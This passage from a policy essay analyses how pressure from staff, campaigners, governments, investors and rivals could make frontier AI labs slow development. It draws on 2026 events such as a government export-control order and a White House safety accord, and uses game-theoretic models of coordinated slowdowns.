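How much weight to give this depends on what the person does at the lab and where they go next. Someone who makes models more capable and is hard to replace slows the lab by leaving, but a person who could stop a dangerous release probably does more good by staying, if the lab listens to them. Benton went to METR, so his knowledge wasn't lost. He thinks the public won't support slowing AI while it can't see what is happening at the frontier, and he wants to help change that.

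For most employees, threatening to leave as a group avoids much of this problem, because nobody has to go if the threat works. But a group threat is harder to organise, and it fails if the leaders suspect that people will stay for their shares.

### What happened when the government withdrew permission

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

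Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but complied within hours. Officials were worried about a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, but the company said the technique had turned up only minor, known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Before the order, Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

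Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, to set up research teams for the government's concerns, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score attempts to bypass safeguards. Conceding seems to have restored access, since officials lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. But Fox Business noted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded them.

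If each of the 19 days had set Anthropic back a day in the race, the order would have cost it about $10 billion in the worked example. Anthropic probably lost much less time than that, because the order didn't forbid training and its other models stayed available. A long ban would have hurt the company more. Its foreign researchers couldn't have used its best models in their own work, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed its plans to go public.

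Anthropic hadn't given in so readily to the Pentagon in February, even though holding out lost it a contract and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. This may be partly because the Pentagon was demanding something Anthropic thought wrong, whereas the June order left it little choice. Losing one customer, even a very powerful one, is also less damaging than losing permission to serve any foreign customer.

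The two disputes should also make campaigners careful about which government powers they call for. A government that can switch off a reckless lab's model overnight can just as easily do the same to a lab that refuses to help with surveillance. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It said the June order did not meet that standard.

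### From public anger to an official threat

Campaigners can't withdraw permission themselves, but they can make the public angry enough that officials want to act. This is roughly what happened when regulators went after Grok's sexualised images. Florida has since become the first American state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint names Altman personally and alleges that the company knowingly offered children an unsafe product, according to a CNN report summarised in uwehook's *The Toll Booth and the Loop*. The state has also opened a criminal investigation.

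Unlike a boycott, an investigation can end in an order that a lab's leaders have to obey. But several things have to happen first. Suppose a scandal has a one-in-three chance of getting an official to take up the matter, the official then has a one-in-three chance of trying to stop the lab's work, and that attempt has a one-in-three chance of delaying the lab by six months. The chance of all three is about 4 percent. In the worked example, that is an expected loss of $3.4 billion, which would justify a concession that delays the lab by about six days. If the concession would only halve the risk, the lab could justify a delay of only about three days.

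These odds are invented, and they would improve much more once an official had publicly threatened to act. A campaigner might therefore achieve more by helping a regulator who already has the power and interest to act than by trying to raise general anger about AI.

Officials also choose their own demands. The administration said it feared that hostile actors would misuse Anthropic's models, and there is little sign that public anger prompted the June order. Florida's complaint is about children. A campaign that wants slower training could spend years building pressure and see officials use it to get age checks, which a lab can add without losing time in the race.

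### Investors and suppliers

Investors and the companies that supply computing power could slow a lab more directly than almost anyone else, but they usually want it to go faster. Investors have the most leverage when a lab is about to raise money. Anthropic depended on public investors' confidence much more before its share sale than after it had raised $81 billion.

Suppliers may be easier for outsiders to pressure. Harris found some evidence, from campaigns against abortion, that boycotting everything a company sells works better than boycotting one type of product across many companies. Harris inferred that Microsoft might be more vulnerable to a boycott over its chatbot than OpenAI is over ChatGPT, because customers can refuse to buy Microsoft's other products. The same reasoning applies to Amazon and Google, which sell computing power to Anthropic. But a supplier that has invested in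 a lab would risk some of what it stands to gain by restraining the lab, and public pressure on its other products would have to outweigh that risk.

### When pressure helps a less careful rival

Labs are most likely to respond to this kind of pressure if their staff care about safety and their leaders want to look responsible. Coxon's resignation was striking partly because Anthropic has a reputation as the more cautious lab. He told Axios that he feared Anthropic would compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he hadn't seen it do so. Robinson's complaint about OpenAI concerned how the company already worked, yet it seems to have attracted less attention.

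Pressure on the most careful lab can make the world less safe. If its rivals are 10 percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe, a six-week delay must lower the risk of catastrophe from the lab's own system by about 0.7 points to keep the overall risk from rising. The delay might well do so if the lab spends the time on testing. If the lab refuses the demand and the staff carry out their threat to leave, the lab is delayed with no gain in safety and loses the people who would have done the testing.

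One sign of this problem is that the researchers or customers a lab loses go to a less careful competitor. Another is that most of the evidence against the lab comes from its own safety reports, while critics ask nothing of a rival that publishes less. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable while OpenAI's model, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws, stayed on sale. Whatever the merits of the order, it gave those customers a reason to try a competitor.

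Amodei's argument for a Race to the Top also supports pressuring the most responsive lab first. After Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed to do the same, and a White House accord recommended similar steps. Rivals are more likely to copy a practice that takes little time. If a lab gives up six months, its rivals may choose to overtake it rather than follow its example.

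### Threats that conceding can't lift

A lab will also hold out if it expects to be punished whatever it does. This can happen when several groups make different demands and none can make the others stop, or when campaigners respond to each concession with a larger demand. The June order raised some of the same difficulty because the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, although Anthropic did know whom to negotiate with.

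Before starting, a campaigner or employee could check whether they can say who would lift the threat, what change would be enough, and by what date the lab would notice the difference. If the lab's leaders ask what would end the dispute and everyone gives them a different answer, the leaders will probably put their effort into withstanding the dispute rather than resolving it.

Some threats fail this test because the lab can't do what its critics want. Coxon's main disagreement with Anthropic's leaders was about whether the United States and China could negotiate an alternative to racing. Anthropic might have kept him a little longer by promising to be more careful, but it couldn't deliver an agreement between two governments.

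## Asking for commitments that bind all rivals

A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. If all the labs delay by the same amount, Δp is zero, so the largest term in the threshold formula, Δp × (W + D × g), is also zero, however much the leaders want the prize and however dangerous they think their rivals are. What a campaign asks for can therefore matter as much as how much pressure it applies. A campaign that could never make one lab delay by six weeks on its own might still get that lab to accept a limit that binds all competing labs.

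### Six weeks with and without the rivals

In the worked example, three labs are level, the prize is $1 trillion and κ is 0.075 a month. The table shows what a six-week delay costs one lab, depending on what the other two do. For the safety gain, suppose that six weeks of extra work make any lab's system 0.1 percentage points safer, three weeks make it 0.05 points safer, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion.

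| What both rivals do | Fall in the lab's chance of winning | Cost with no belief gap | Cost with a 1-point gap | Cost with a 10-point gap | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 2.3 points | $23 billion | $45 billion | $250 billion | $31 billion |
| Delay by three weeks | 1.1 points | $11 billion | $23 billion | $125 billion | $66 billion |
| Delay by six weeks | None | None | None | None | $100 billion |

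A delay shared by all the labs improves safety more than a delay by one lab, because it makes the winner safer whichever lab wins, not only if the lab that chose to delay does.

Leaders with a one-point belief gap should refuse to delay alone, but they should accept without any pressure if their rivals match half the delay. Leaders with a ten-point gap would still need to avoid about $59 billion of reputational losses before accepting a half-matched delay, compared with about $217 billion if their rivals did not delay. With full matching, neither the belief gap nor κ makes any difference. In a race close to winner-take-all, with κ at 0.5, a lone delay costs $133 billion even without a belief gap, while a fully matched delay still costs none of the prize.

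A shared delay makes every lab's profits arrive six weeks later, which costs a lab that is level with its rivals about $2 billion at the discount rate of 0.25 percent a month that Gan assumes. Patients also wait longer for new treatments, so a leader who came to AI hoping to cure diseases could mind a shared delay more than a delay at their own lab alone.

The same rule can also delay labs by different amounts. A cap on computing power for research would hardly slow a lab that was already near the cap. A Chinese lab that kept going at full speed would count as a rival that hadn't matched the commitment. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone.

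### One careful lab or three

Gan compares restraint by one lab with a common rule. In the main example, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The common rule that maximises their combined payoff cuts research to 0.06 percent of computing power, extends development to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent.

If one lab adopts that pace alone, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This is about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint has similar results.

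| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's gain that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The restraint behind these gains sharply lowers a lab's chance of winning if its rivals don't match it. By Gan's formulas, a lab that cut its research to 0.06 percent would arrive about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1 percent chance of winning. A lab that cut it to 10 percent would arrive about ten months after them, and its chance would fall from 33 to about 20 percent. If all three labs made the same cut, no lab's chance would change.

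A less drastic common rule can still help. The best rule that delays the labs by at most a year lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent. The possible reduction is smaller when the initial risk is lower. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk, the unrestricted common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

One might hope that restraint would spread because rivals under less pressure can relax, but they might speed up instead. When one lab drops back, each of the others becomes likelier to win. It then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. With three or more labs, it also moves closer to even odds, where a little extra speed changes its chances most. For small amounts of restraint, Gan finds that the rivals slow down if

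W / B > N × (N − 2)

and speed up if the left-hand side is smaller. W is the prize, B is what a lab is worth without it, and N is the number of labs.

With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows a little. With three labs it is 3, which equals the ratio in Gan's main example, so the rivals there don't respond to a small change. With five it is 15, and the others speed up unless winning makes a lab more than 16 times as valuable as losing. So a campaigner who persuades one of five labs to hold back shouldn't count on the other four to follow.

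### Why a shared pledge unravels

In Gan's model, labs would break a promise to slow down together even if they would all gain from slowing down. If all three labs are keeping to the common pace and one speeds up to arrive a month early, the added danger lowers its expected payoff by about 0.08 percent. But earlier profits raise the payoff by 0.25 percent, and better odds of winning raise it by another 2.5 percent. The lab gains 33 times as much as it loses, and the other two have the same incentive to speed up.

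In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace and keeps it, so no lab can react when a rival cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Each can keep pace with safety research as long as the other does, and race for good if the other ever breaks away. This arrangement holds whenever both firms earn more by keeping pace than by racing, provided the threat to race is believable. No court has to enforce it, because cheating would start a race that leaves the cheater worse off.

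The arrangement depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing, but labs often keep their best models private. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between when a firm builds a model and when its rival learns about it. A firm that cheats can race ahead during the lag and keep the lead it gains before its rival responds. If the danger is low, the firms won't hold back however short the lag is. If the danger is high enough, they can hold back however long the lag is. At levels of danger in between, they can hold back only if the lag is short.

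To see how short the lag must be, suppose as before that profits grow by 40 percent a year if both firms race and 20 percent if both keep pace. Suppose also that a firm's own progress affects its profits twice as much as its rival's does, and that both firms discount future profits at 50 percent a year. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the longest workable lag is about two years if racing carries a constant yearly hazard of 0.3. It falls to about four months if the hazard is 0.22, which is barely high enough for cooperation to be possible. Two labs with slightly different estimates of the danger could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether they can trust each other.

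Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the lag. This would help only if rival labs hear what the evaluators find.

### From the July petition to Amodei's plan

Many people at the labs also think slowing down has to be a joint decision. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed in July 2026, urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios, the signatories said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". By September, the petition had 1,386 signatories.

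The signatories didn't all want the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. Dean Ball, a policy writer who also signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, according to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a survey of the debate that August.

Altman told reporters that pacing AI was in everyone's interest, and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. Companies don't usually help draft their employees' protests. But the signatories were asking OpenAI to give up only what its competitors would also have to give up, and the framework didn't exist yet, so supporting it committed Altman to very little. His reaction is poor evidence that his staff forced him into anything, but it fits the threshold formula, which implies that leaders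 who refuse to slow down alone may agree to do so if their rivals do too.

Senator Bernie Sanders asked for more in August, when he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg and told them to pause. He quoted their companies' earlier promises to stop if the danger became too great, and warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they didn't pause. Writing to three rivals at once was sensible, but Sanders left out Google and xAI and gave no end date. Each recipient would have had to assume that at least two competitors would carry on for as long as the pause lasted.

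Amodei's September plan has three steps, which differ in who has to agree:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
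3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps needn't happen strictly in order. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the formula, his view means that each month of delay brings a larger safety gain, and a shared delay multiplies that gain.

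Altman and Musk both welcomed the plan. But Karpf doubts that evaluators can work without government penalties behind them. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for jobs at the lab, and that matching those salaries would require money from people invested in the company. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Such conflicts of interest are a bigger problem for a common rule than for a lab's own promises, because rivals have to trust the evaluator's word before they slow down.

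### What the White House accord leaves out

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

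Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure any problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

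The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and left open the possibility of laws later. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Five competing labs accepted the same terms on the same day, so none of them had to fear that a rival would refuse. But the terms don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Turning the terms into law would make them binding but wouldn't change this incentive. The labs Gan describes slow down only if they share a common rule on research or if they all publish their discoveries about capabilities at once, so that nobody can get ahead. None of the five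 labs has offered to publish its discoveries this way.

Audits could still make the race safer. Gan estimates how much by imposing more safety work on every lab in a model. If safety's share of computing power rose from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, a slightly larger drop than one lab achieves by practically leaving the race. The labs offset some of the gain by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. That would leave no computing power for customers, whose payments the model ignores, so real labs would probably offset less. But the accord doesn't require five times as much safety work, and Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

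The audits may be more valuable as preparation for a speed limit. An auditor who already knows what a lab is training could quickly tell if the lab broke the limit. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. If rivals never see them, a lab that cheats can build as large a lead as before.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A lab that refuses to slow down alone can still say what it would do if others joined. Anthropic's current policy ties a delay partly to its place in the race, but leaves the judgement to its own leaders. Outsiders can check such a promise only if they can tell whether the condition has been met and whether the lab then kept its word.

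For example, a lab could promise not to start any training run above a stated size for six weeks from 1 March, provided that four named rivals promise the same by 1 February. Evaluators inside each lab would report to all five labs every week. Any lab could start large runs again if another broke the promise or shut out its evaluators.

The weekly reports would limit how much an honest lab could lose. Suppose the lab stops completely and loses a day for every day it is stopped, while two rivals who were level with it secretly carry on. In the worked example, the lab loses about $4 billion of its expected prize if it finds out after a week, and $48 billion if it finds out after three months. The former Humane League campaigner worried in 2023 that a lab couldn't calculate the most it would lose by slowing down, but frequent checks make that calculation possible.

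Competition law is an obstacle, because competitors generally may not agree to hold back their products. Amodei says some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even regular meetings under the accord may raise antitrust concerns. But American authorities weigh the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and standards against the harm to competition, instead of banning them outright. Gan's model supports treating safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output, though it doesn't show that exempting them would be harmless.

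Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, proposes using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Under his proposal, an industry group would pay for independent testing, share safety practices and enforce coordinated delays. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention warn it could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies, which have reason to favour a rule that freezes the gaps between labs.

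If a law set the limit, the labs wouldn't need to agree with each other. Amodei's November proposals for legislation include a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A campaigner can ask a single lab to support such a law, and its leaders can endorse it without falling behind. They could also endorse it because they expect it to fail, so what they tell legislators in private is better evidence of their support than a public endorsement.

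A more basic objection is that conditional promises let every lab wait for the others. If five labs each promise to slow down once the other four have done so, all five can race forever without breaking their word. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher also quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that they shouldn't wait, because the situation is now so dangerous that stopping is rational for each lab, and because one lab's stopping makes it easier for the next. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports him if the danger is high enough. In Gan's model, the other labs would follow only part of the way, if at all. Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for anyone, but it gave up far less than Irving was asking for.

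Labs that do want conditions can avoid the deadlock by having their commitments take effect on the same day, once enough rivals have signed. The first to sign then gives up nothing while the others hesitate. The leaders can still make the promise worthless by requiring signatures they will never get, such as one from every AI developer in the world. They should be able to name the few rivals that could overtake them in six weeks, and require only those rivals to sign.
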